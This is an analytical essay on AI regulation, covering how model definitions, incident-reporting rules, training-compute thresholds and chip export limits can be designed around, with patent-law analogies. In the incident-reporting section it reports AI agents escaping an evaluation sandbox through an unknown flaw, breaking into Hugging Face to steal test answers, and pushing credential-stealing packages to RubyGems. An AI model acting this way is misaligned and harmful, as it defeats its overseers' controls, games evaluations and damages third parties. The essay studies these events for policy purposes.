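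*Small distilled models.* *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes how distillation can pass on even the reasoning that developers built into large models through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a family of smaller models. On a hard American school mathematics competition, R1 solved about 80% of the problems, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters about 73%, and one with seven billion about 55%. All the distilled models fall under the 100-billion-parameter line.

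*Several models under one scaffold.* A 2024 technique called mixture of agents passes each model's answer to other models, which use it to improve their own. The law firm Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* reports that researchers combined six openly available models this way and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, at lower running cost. The benchmark uses an automated judge to approximate which chat answers people prefer, so the result shows little about dangerous skills. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion by agents running on two different OpenAI models.

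| Change | Element at issue | Does the sample definition cover it? | How much ability survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid state-space | Transformer | Doubtful, and no if no attention layers remain | Nearly all, in models of moderate size |
| Diffusion | None | Yes, if the model is large enough | Nearly all, at eight billion parameters |
| Mixture of experts | 100 billion parameters | Yes, if the count includes inactive parameters | All |
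| Small distilled | 100 billion parameters | No | Most at 32 billion and much less at seven billion, in mathematics |
| Several models, one scaffold | 100 billion parameters, model by model | No, if each model is under the line | More than GPT-4o's, on one chat benchmark |

The hybrid models replace an element with something else that does the same job. A patent owner could then invoke the doctrine of equivalents, but an AI statute has no such doctrine unless a legislature writes one. A distilled model omits the size element and loses some ability. The combined system splits the features among its parts, so the system may have all of them although no single model does. Biden's order was open to splitting because it defined an AI model as "a component of an information system" and applied the dual-use definition to that component.

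None of the changes in the table removes gradient descent. Developers have no practical substitute for it at scale, so a definition based on that element alone would be nearly impossible to design around, but it would also cover harmless systems such as spam filters. The sample definition needs its other elements to exclude those systems, and those are the elements that developers can change.

The comparisons behind the table are limited because the hybrid and diffusion models were well below the 100-billion line, and the tests measured general ability, not the ability to help make a weapon. Some substitutions have not been tried at scale. Fenwick & West describe a transformer that avoids matrix multiplication, the operation that takes the most compute in training, and uses as little as a tenth of the memory, but its makers had built it only up to about three billion parameters. Developers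 adopted all of these designs to save money or time, much as the early carmakers chose the Otto engine.

### When several firms share the training

A scaffold splits the elements of a definition between models, and firms can also split them among themselves. Patent law has a rule for this. When a patent claims a method, its elements are steps, which different people can perform. If a company carries out four steps and its customers carry out the fifth, nobody has performed the whole method. Lawyers call this divided infringement.

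The Federal Circuit set the modern test for infringement when several parties perform a method's steps in *Akamai v. Limelight* (2015). Akamai held rights in a method of delivering web content from a network of servers. Limelight ran a competing network and performed most of the steps, but its customers tagged the files to be delivered. The court kept the old rule that one party must be responsible for every step, but defined responsibility broadly. A party is responsible for a step that someone else performs if it directs or controls that person, which includes making a benefit conditional on the step and setting how or when the person performs it. Parties in a joint enterprise are also responsible for each other's steps. Limelight's customers had to tag their files to use the service, and Limelight told them how, so the court restored a jury's verdict against Limelight.

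Apple's second redesign divided the work between two devices, but Apple made both, so nobody doubted who was responsible. If a statute covers only a single person who trains a single model with the listed features, developers could try to avoid it by splitting the work among several people or several models.

Suppose one firm pretrains a large model and another does the reinforcement learning that makes it good at breaking into networks. If the first firm supplies the weights on condition that the second trains them to the first firm's specification and schedule, the *Akamai* test would treat the first firm as having done both stages. If the two firms fund the project together and share control of it, each would probably be responsible for both stages. But if the first firm publishes its weights, or sells them and has no further involvement, it doesn't control the second firm's training,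 and neither firm would count as having done both stages. Publishing weights is common, so the test would miss an ordinary way of dividing training.

SB 53 partly prevents developers from avoiding its compute threshold by splitting up training. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a company can't escape by dividing its own training into stages. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold. If two unrelated firms split a model's training and each used a little over half the necessary amount, both could argue that they fall short. Even sister companies might try this argument, because the definition of a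 "large" developer counts affiliates' revenue but the compute provision doesn't mention affiliates. A court could well reject the argument if the firms planned the split together.

Biden's order addressed the same situation by covering models that someone could easily modify to be dangerous, so the firm that did the pretraining might have had duties whatever a later firm did. Unlike a patent court, a legislature doesn't need to find a wrongdoer, so it can also put a duty on whoever finishes the model and count everyone's earlier work towards the total.

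### A list of harms that missed a real event

Legislators also write lists of harms, which have elements too. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office. An event in July 2026 can be used to test that definition.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off the safety filters that normally block such attacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena recount that the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and data sets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Roughly 700 of the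 about 1,200 agents involved joined the attack.

The EU definition in Article 3(49), quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), compares these harms with the breach.

| Listed harm | The Hugging Face breach |
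|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | None |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure in EU law |
| Infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights | Nothing serious enough on the public record |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | "Property" appears to mean physical objects |

On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report. LawAI attributes the gap to the order in which the Act was written. The drafters first regulated AI systems with a specific purpose and wrote the incident definition for those. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and reused the definition unchanged.

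The Commission has tried to fill the gap by interpretation. Its guidelines on general-purpose models treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and give the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as an example. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed contains similar wording. LawAI argues that "self" shows a model can be the attacker as well as the target, and that this reading fits the duty's purpose of keeping regulators informed. The argument about purpose seems right, but neither document binds a court, and a company with a reason to stay silent could rely on the Act's own words.

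OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI reported only one of them. Two incidents at one company are weak evidence for this, and the Hugging Face breach was already public, so OpenAI had little to lose by reporting it.

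The Act's reach is also uncertain because its rules apply to models on the EU market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI finds a firmer basis for a duty to report in the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on July 9 while the incident was under way. If the internal model had acted alone, a duty to report would have been harder to establish, although the harm to Hugging Face might have been the same.

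American state laws do no better. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Arnold and Llerena note that three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, which avoids the European difficulty, but this made no difference to a breach that cost far less than a billion dollars.

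The remaining category requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena assess the incident against each condition. The agents did get around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public record does not show whether they tried to hide it. The test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception, so the testing condition is arguably met. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to show, since the breach injured nobody and cost little. A developer would often have to investigate to find out whether the conditions held, although a report is meant to start that investigation.

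LawAI proposes that California replace these conditions with events that an outsider could observe. Developers would have to report when a model circumvents their controls, when a model carries out an autonomous cyberattack, or when someone steals unreleased weights, whether or not harm follows. The state's emergency services office could add categories by regulation. Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else that, in their own opinion, bears materially on public safety. LawAI argues that this last clause creates no legal uncertainty, despite its breadth, because a company always knows its own opinion, but the clause also leaves the judgement to the company that has to make the report.

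## Training-compute thresholds and how capable models fall below them

A count of operations leaves lawyers much less to argue about than a word like "broad" or "designed". Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have therefore all used training compute to pick out the models that carry the heaviest duties. California and New York both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. But a capable model can still fall outside the literal scope of a numerical threshold. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reported a December 4, 2026 disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

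### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a movable decimal point). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

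The Act's compute threshold creates only a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities equivalent, and it can amend the threshold.

Under Recital 111, the training-compute total includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and synthetic data generation. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines with an annex on estimating the total from either the hardware or the model's architecture.

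The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 1,000 chips running at full speed for a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, and about 10,000 to reach 10²⁶.

The architecture method commonly approximates training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Only active parameters count in a mixture-of-experts model, so DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, would need about 45 trillion. Counting parameters would therefore rank DeepSeek-R1 as much the larger of the two models, even though training it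 on the same text would take less compute.

The Commission's guidelines also address when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, they assume a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. When several organisations build a model together, the coordinator is usually the responsible provider, which partly closes the loophole of dividing training among them.

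The one-third test sets a high threshold. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1% of pretraining compute in most cases, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of. They also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. On those figures, a company could make someone else's model far more capable and stay well below the threshold. Reinforcement learning runs have since grown, so some modifications may now reach it.

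California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer. The heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. California has no counterpart to the Commission's power of designation, so a model whose training total is 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, whatever it can do.

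New York's RAISE Act originally had a wider definition. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute, as well as any model derived from a frontier model by distillation. An amendment deleted both the dollar figure and the distillation clause, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislature had passed the bill in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

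| Law | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | Can the law reach a model below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | In force | Yes, if the Commission designates it |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No |

The two deletions in New York had opposite effects. Removing the dollar figure strengthened the law, because the figure was an extra element, like the cost minimum in California's vetoed SB 1047. Removing the distillation clause weakened it. That clause worked like a second independent claim and would have covered a small model that had learned from a large one, however few operations the small model's own training took. Without it, the law covers such a model only if its training passes 10²⁶ operations. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law, and *Regulating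 the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares it with the other two.

### Four routes to a capable model below the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos identified four techniques that can give a model frontier abilities while keeping its training compute under a threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists them as fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. The counting rules treat them differently.

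In both Europe and California, a developer that fine-tunes its own smaller model must count the compute from training and fine-tuning together, but fine-tuning adds little. If the smaller model took 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuning added 14%, the total is 1.14 × 10²⁵, about a ninth of California's threshold. But if the improvement from fine-tuning is worth a fivefold increase in compute, the model performs as though it had been trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and if it is worth a twentyfold increase, 2 × 10²⁶.

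A developer can reuse parts of a network that somebody has already trained, or train a new model on an existing model's outputs, which is called distillation. In both cases the new model inherits ability that took a great deal of compute to produce, and the legal question is whether that compute counts toward the new model's total. Recital 111 mentions synthetic data, which suggests that operations used to run a teacher model to produce training examples count. It doesn't mention the much larger number used to train the teacher. California counts a developer's modifications to a preceding foundation model, but a distilled model arguably isn't a modified version of its teacher.

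Model expansion means training a small network first, then adding layers or widening the existing ones and continuing to train. The larger network keeps what the smaller one learned. If one company does all of this, the compute from both stages should count toward California's threshold, so the total falls only if expansion uses less compute than training the larger network from scratch. If the company expands a small model that somebody else published, the compute from the earlier stage may not count.

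No law in the table counts inference compute. A model can make up for less training by working longer on each problem, for instance by writing out more reasoning or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that uses inference heavily. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the ratio surely varies with the task. The developer pays for the extra computation every time somebody uses the model. That expense would matter to a company with millions of customers, but not to someone who needs a single answer about how to make a pathogen, which is the kind of user lawmakers worry about most.

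All four techniques are ordinary engineering. Developers fine-tune, distil and scale up inference because it makes better products for less money, so a regulator would find it hard to show that any of them did it to escape a law. Evasion and drift are still worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. In evasion, a developer chooses a method because of where the threshold is, and lawmakers can respond with better rules for counting compute. In drift, everybody's methods improve while the threshold stays the same. Better counting rules don't help with drift, because the operations that improved methods save are never performed and so can't be counted.

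### Why cutting compute should cut capability

The best-known defence of compute thresholds comes from Heim and Koessler, who argue that evasion is mostly self-defeating. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in pretraining and how well the model predicts text, and better prediction tends to bring better performance on tasks. A developer who shrinks a training run to get under a threshold therefore usually ends up with a weaker and less dangerous model, which is the law's aim. In this respect, training compute is like the light detector in Masimo's patent claim.

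Heim and Koessler say this argument holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". They describe algorithmic improvement as a gradual progression of techniques that regulators can follow by updating the threshold. They also want regulators to use the threshold only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and to base developers' obligations on evaluations.

How quickly the filter wears out depends on the rate of improvement. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, after t years it takes

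C(t) = C₀ / 6ᵗ

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would then take 10²⁵.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then fourteen months later a model as capable as one that had just crossed the threshold at enactment would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold. The EU's Act entered into force in August 2024, and at the same rate the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 65 over the 28 months to December 2026. A model equivalent to one that used 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would then need about 1.5 × 10²³, not far above the level at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose.

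These results are sensitive to the rate. The tenfold fall takes 25 months at threefold a year and 12 months at tenfold a year. The sixfold figure is also an average, and the compute needed for an individual capability may fall faster or more slowly.

Whether the drift matters depends on the law's purpose. If legislators are worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon, each efficiency gain lets more models with that capability fall below the threshold. If they only want to regulate the leading developers, larger training runs could offset those gains. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and if that had continued, the leading models would have moved steadily further above any fixed threshold. SB 53's findings describe a law aimed at the frontier, so California could reasonably have relied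 on this trend.

### Anthropic's disclosure

McCandlish's statement is the best evidence so far that the trend did not keep the threshold effective. McCandlish says people generally overestimate the compute that Claude models need, and that many of the year's models used considerably less than 10²⁶. That figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. These models are therefore outside the definition under California's rule too.

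Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further on the same day. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports his view that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶. Compute still matters a great deal to Anthropic, but the company uses much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and the total for one run no longer shows how strong the model is.

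The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10²⁶ operations to train its largest models, Fable and Mythos, and probably Opus 5.5 too. If Nesov is right, SB 53 still covers the company's strongest systems, and Anthropic, with revenue far above $500 million, remains a large frontier developer with duties under the Act. The models below the threshold are the next strongest, though they were still near the frontier when Anthropic released them.

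Nesov's earlier estimates cast some doubt on another of Heim and Koessler's arguments, that outsiders can verify training compute. Nesov estimated from prices and chip supplies that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now accepts that the real figure was probably much lower. Part of the uncertainty comes from numerical precision. Chips can calculate with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's Rubin chips are more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers, so someone who knows only the number of chips and the running time can be wrong by a factor of four. A regulator with access to the developer's records would do better, but one without them can't tell who is near the threshold, and under SB 53 the developer has to recognise that it has crossed it.

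Heim and Koessler's defence survives in part, because nothing in the disclosure contradicts their claim that, with methods held fixed, less compute makes a weaker model. Nesov's guess that the strongest Claude models are the ones above 10²⁶ fits that claim well. There is also no sign that Anthropic kept its runs small to avoid SB 53, a law it supported. But the disclosure does undermine the expectation that a fixed number would keep covering frontier models until regulators updated it. It also makes compute riskier to use as a first filter. The threshold should err on the low side, because a dangerous model below it never gets evaluated, while a harmless model above it only loses some time to an evaluation.

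Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion. According to IT之家, McCandlish recalled that the company had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold would cover more Claude models and affect the company more than most others. Anthropic deserves some credit for recommending a rule it expects to have that effect. But McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' figures, so the comparison is a guess.

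The same caution applies to McCandlish's remark that reliance on the 10²⁶ line had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, since the models involved belonged to OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena, as described above, traced the gap to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Both explanations could be right. A developer has nothing to report about a model below the line, and it has to report events involving a model above the line only if they meet the definition. Lowering the threshold would fix only the first problem. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reported that SB 53 did not cover the breach. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

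Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would offset only about 15 months of progress. The compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, so capabilities that needed 10²⁵ operations on the day of the change would by then need 10²⁴. California could keep lowering the threshold, but each step would cover more small developers, and Heim and Koessler warn that the burden on them and on the regulator would grow. SB 53's revenue test eases this burden, since a start-up with one modest model would escape the heaviest duties whatever the compute threshold. US export controls on AI chips also rely on numerical thresholds, which have their own problems.

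### A threshold on pretraining loss

If better algorithms make a count of inputs misleading, a regulator could measure what the training produced instead. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed doing this with pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. To compute it, someone runs the model on text it hasn't seen, notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

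loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives token i. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

Pachocki argues that most new abilities come from better compression of text, and that the many post-training techniques mainly draw on abilities the model already has. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't top out as benchmarks do, and is available before the reinforcement learning stage. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a specified milestone.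 Pachocki proposes these limits as an industry standard, but a statute could equally use them as proxy thresholds.

OpenAI published its own loss figures to support the idea. It tested the 13 models in the series on a fixed sample of its own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for the research organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, so at the recent pace the company would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

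The acceleration also counts against Heim and Koessler's hope that the link between compute and capability would weaken gradually, since by this measure progress in 2026 has been far from gradual. However, METR did not find a comparable jump in a combined index of benchmark scores, so how quickly a compute threshold becomes outdated depends on which measure of capability one trusts.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in early December. Kaplan shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight and calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it would be a poor limit by itself because it does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. The figures below, reported by 机器之心, show pretraining loss and a capability score, which is Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI builds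 from many benchmarks. Each company measured loss on its own text, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

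The three Claude Sonnet models have the same loss, yet the last scores more than ten points above the first. OpenAI's models are a bigger problem for the proposal. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores twelve points higher. The table is also evidence against Heim and Koessler's advice to exclude everything after pretraining from the compute total. In 2024 they could reasonably say that fine-tuning was too small to matter. But o1's pretraining loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's, so nearly all of the 15-point gap between them came from later stages. The EU and California were right to count those stages, although a count of operations doesn't measure how much ability each stage added.

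Pretraining loss is also easy to distort. Customers never see it and wouldn't pay more for a model with a lower loss, so a developer near a limit loses almost nothing if its figure looks worse. Kaplan points out that small changes to the training procedure, or a training objective other than predicting the next token, can raise the loss without hurting the finished product. None of this requires bad faith, since diffusion language models, which developers adopted for other reasons, already use a different objective. A low capability score is harder to fake, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about its tests.

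Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. Nobody would get away with something that extreme, and they think auditors could catch the cruder tricks by reading the training code and trying to draw out hidden abilities. They are less sure about changes that a developer could defend on technical grounds.

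Models are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72, so the second looks much closer to a limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared test set. A statute would also have to measure loss per character, or per some other unit that doesn't depend on how a model divides text, and specify which version of the model to test.

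Kaplan's last objection is that developers facing a limit on pretraining would probably take a smaller pretrained model and apply much heavier reinforcement learning, and could even move next-token prediction into that later stage. Apple kept its blood-oxygen feature in much the same way, by moving one calculation from the watch to the phone. Kaplan thinks the resulting model could be more dangerous than the one the limit prevented, because heavy optimisation teaches a model to exploit any mistake in the rewards, and Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments in which such mistakes can occur.

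As evidence, Kaplan gives scores for misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that went through the same round of later training. Lower scores are better, and they fall as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. It covers only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the test. OpenAI has the opposite worry, because its researchers found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which would leave less for a monitor to read.

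Larsen and colleagues would still adopt a loss limit as part of a larger scheme. Their main reservation is that companies would keep inventing better algorithms without using them, and progress would jump if the limit lapsed or somebody stole the methods. They also find it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and how much of a company's AI research the AI does itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and those evaluators could test unreleased models.

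## AI chip export controls and the chips built to fit under them

The US export controls on AI chips are the best-documented case of a company redesigning a product to stay below a legal threshold, because anyone can read a chip's specifications, while only a developer knows for certain how much compute went into its model. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell China any chip above certain performance limits. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the world's AI chips, has designed several products to fall just below these limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the controls, has changed the limits in response, usually much later.

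### October 2022: two conditions joined by "and"

BIS wanted to slow China's use of AI in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to memory.
- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

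Both figures matter in training. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of them, and the chips have to exchange results at every step. If the links are slow, the processors wait. Nvidia's published specifications give these figures for its two leading chips of the time and their Chinese versions:

| Chip | Processing performance | Chip-to-chip link (GB/s) | Covered in October 2022? |
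|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No |

For the A800 and H800, Nvidia kept the processors unchanged and slowed the links between chips. The rule also counted a chip's connection to its host computer, but that added only 64 gigabytes a second for the A800 and 128 for the H800, so both stayed under the limit of 600. Like a patent claim with two elements, the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, and Nvidia's new chips met only one. The rule kept the A100 out of China but allowed the H800, which had about three times the A100's processing performance.

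BIS wrote its rule to cover chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed speed, so a maker could not sell a fast chip with a software limit that the buyer could remove. Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. By contrast, Customs cleared Apple's first redesigned watch even though an owner could restore the banned feature.

The A800 became public on November 7, 2022, a month after the rule. The government had already written to Nvidia on August 26, requiring licences for the A100, the H100 and any future chip that matched the A100 on both measures. Ten weeks from that letter to the A800 is very little time in chip-making, but Nvidia managed it because it needed only a version of an existing chip with slower links. The H800 followed in March 2023.

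### What the H800 preserved

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s in just under two months. To work around the slow links between chips, its engineers wrote low-level code that set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to manage traffic between chips, and they scheduled that traffic to overlap with calculation.

DeepSeek used about 15% of its chips' processing blocks and a good deal of skilled labour to make up for the missing bandwidth, and still produced one of the strongest open models of its time. This evidence comes from one unusually capable team. A US official later alleged that DeepSeek also had access to large numbers of H100s, while Nvidia said the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. If the official was right, less of DeepSeek's success can be attributed to the H800.

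BIS reached a similar view of such chips before V3 existed. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency said it had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to controlled ones.

### October 2023: two formulas

The 2023 rule dropped chip-to-chip speed from the definition and relied on two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) tidies up the earlier performance figure:

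TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C) that the chip can do in a second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. A chip that works at several bit lengths takes its highest score. Performance density then divides by the chip's size:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

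The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data. The rule uses the speed without skipping, which is about 989 trillion. Nvidia's figure already counts the multiplication and addition separately, so the remaining arithmetic is short:

H100: TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824, and density = 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4

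H20: TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368, and density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports a later official quota of 790 million TPP per country, which the law firm equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, which agrees with the H100 result.

For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 thresholds combine as follows.

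| TPP | Covered if performance density is |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Anything |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | Never covered |

The H20, which Nvidia made for China, is in the third row. Its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold. If its TPP had been 2,400, the controls would have covered it at the same density.

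BIS added a density test to stop buyers from combining smaller chips to match a restricted one. A quarter-size H100 would have a TPP of 3,956, which is below the 4,800 threshold. But its area would shrink in proportion, so its density would still be 19.4 and the rule would cover it. The density test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, which leaves a small gap, since a tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,582. Ten such chips would have the H100's total processing power, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many parts.

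A company can also lower a chip's performance density by increasing its die area. BIS guarded against the cheapest way to do this, which is to add silicon with older transistors, by counting only logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Nvidia instead lowered the H20's density by keeping the H100's full-size die and leaving most of its processing power unavailable. This design-around is expensive because Nvidia pays to make a large die but sells about 15% of its processing power.

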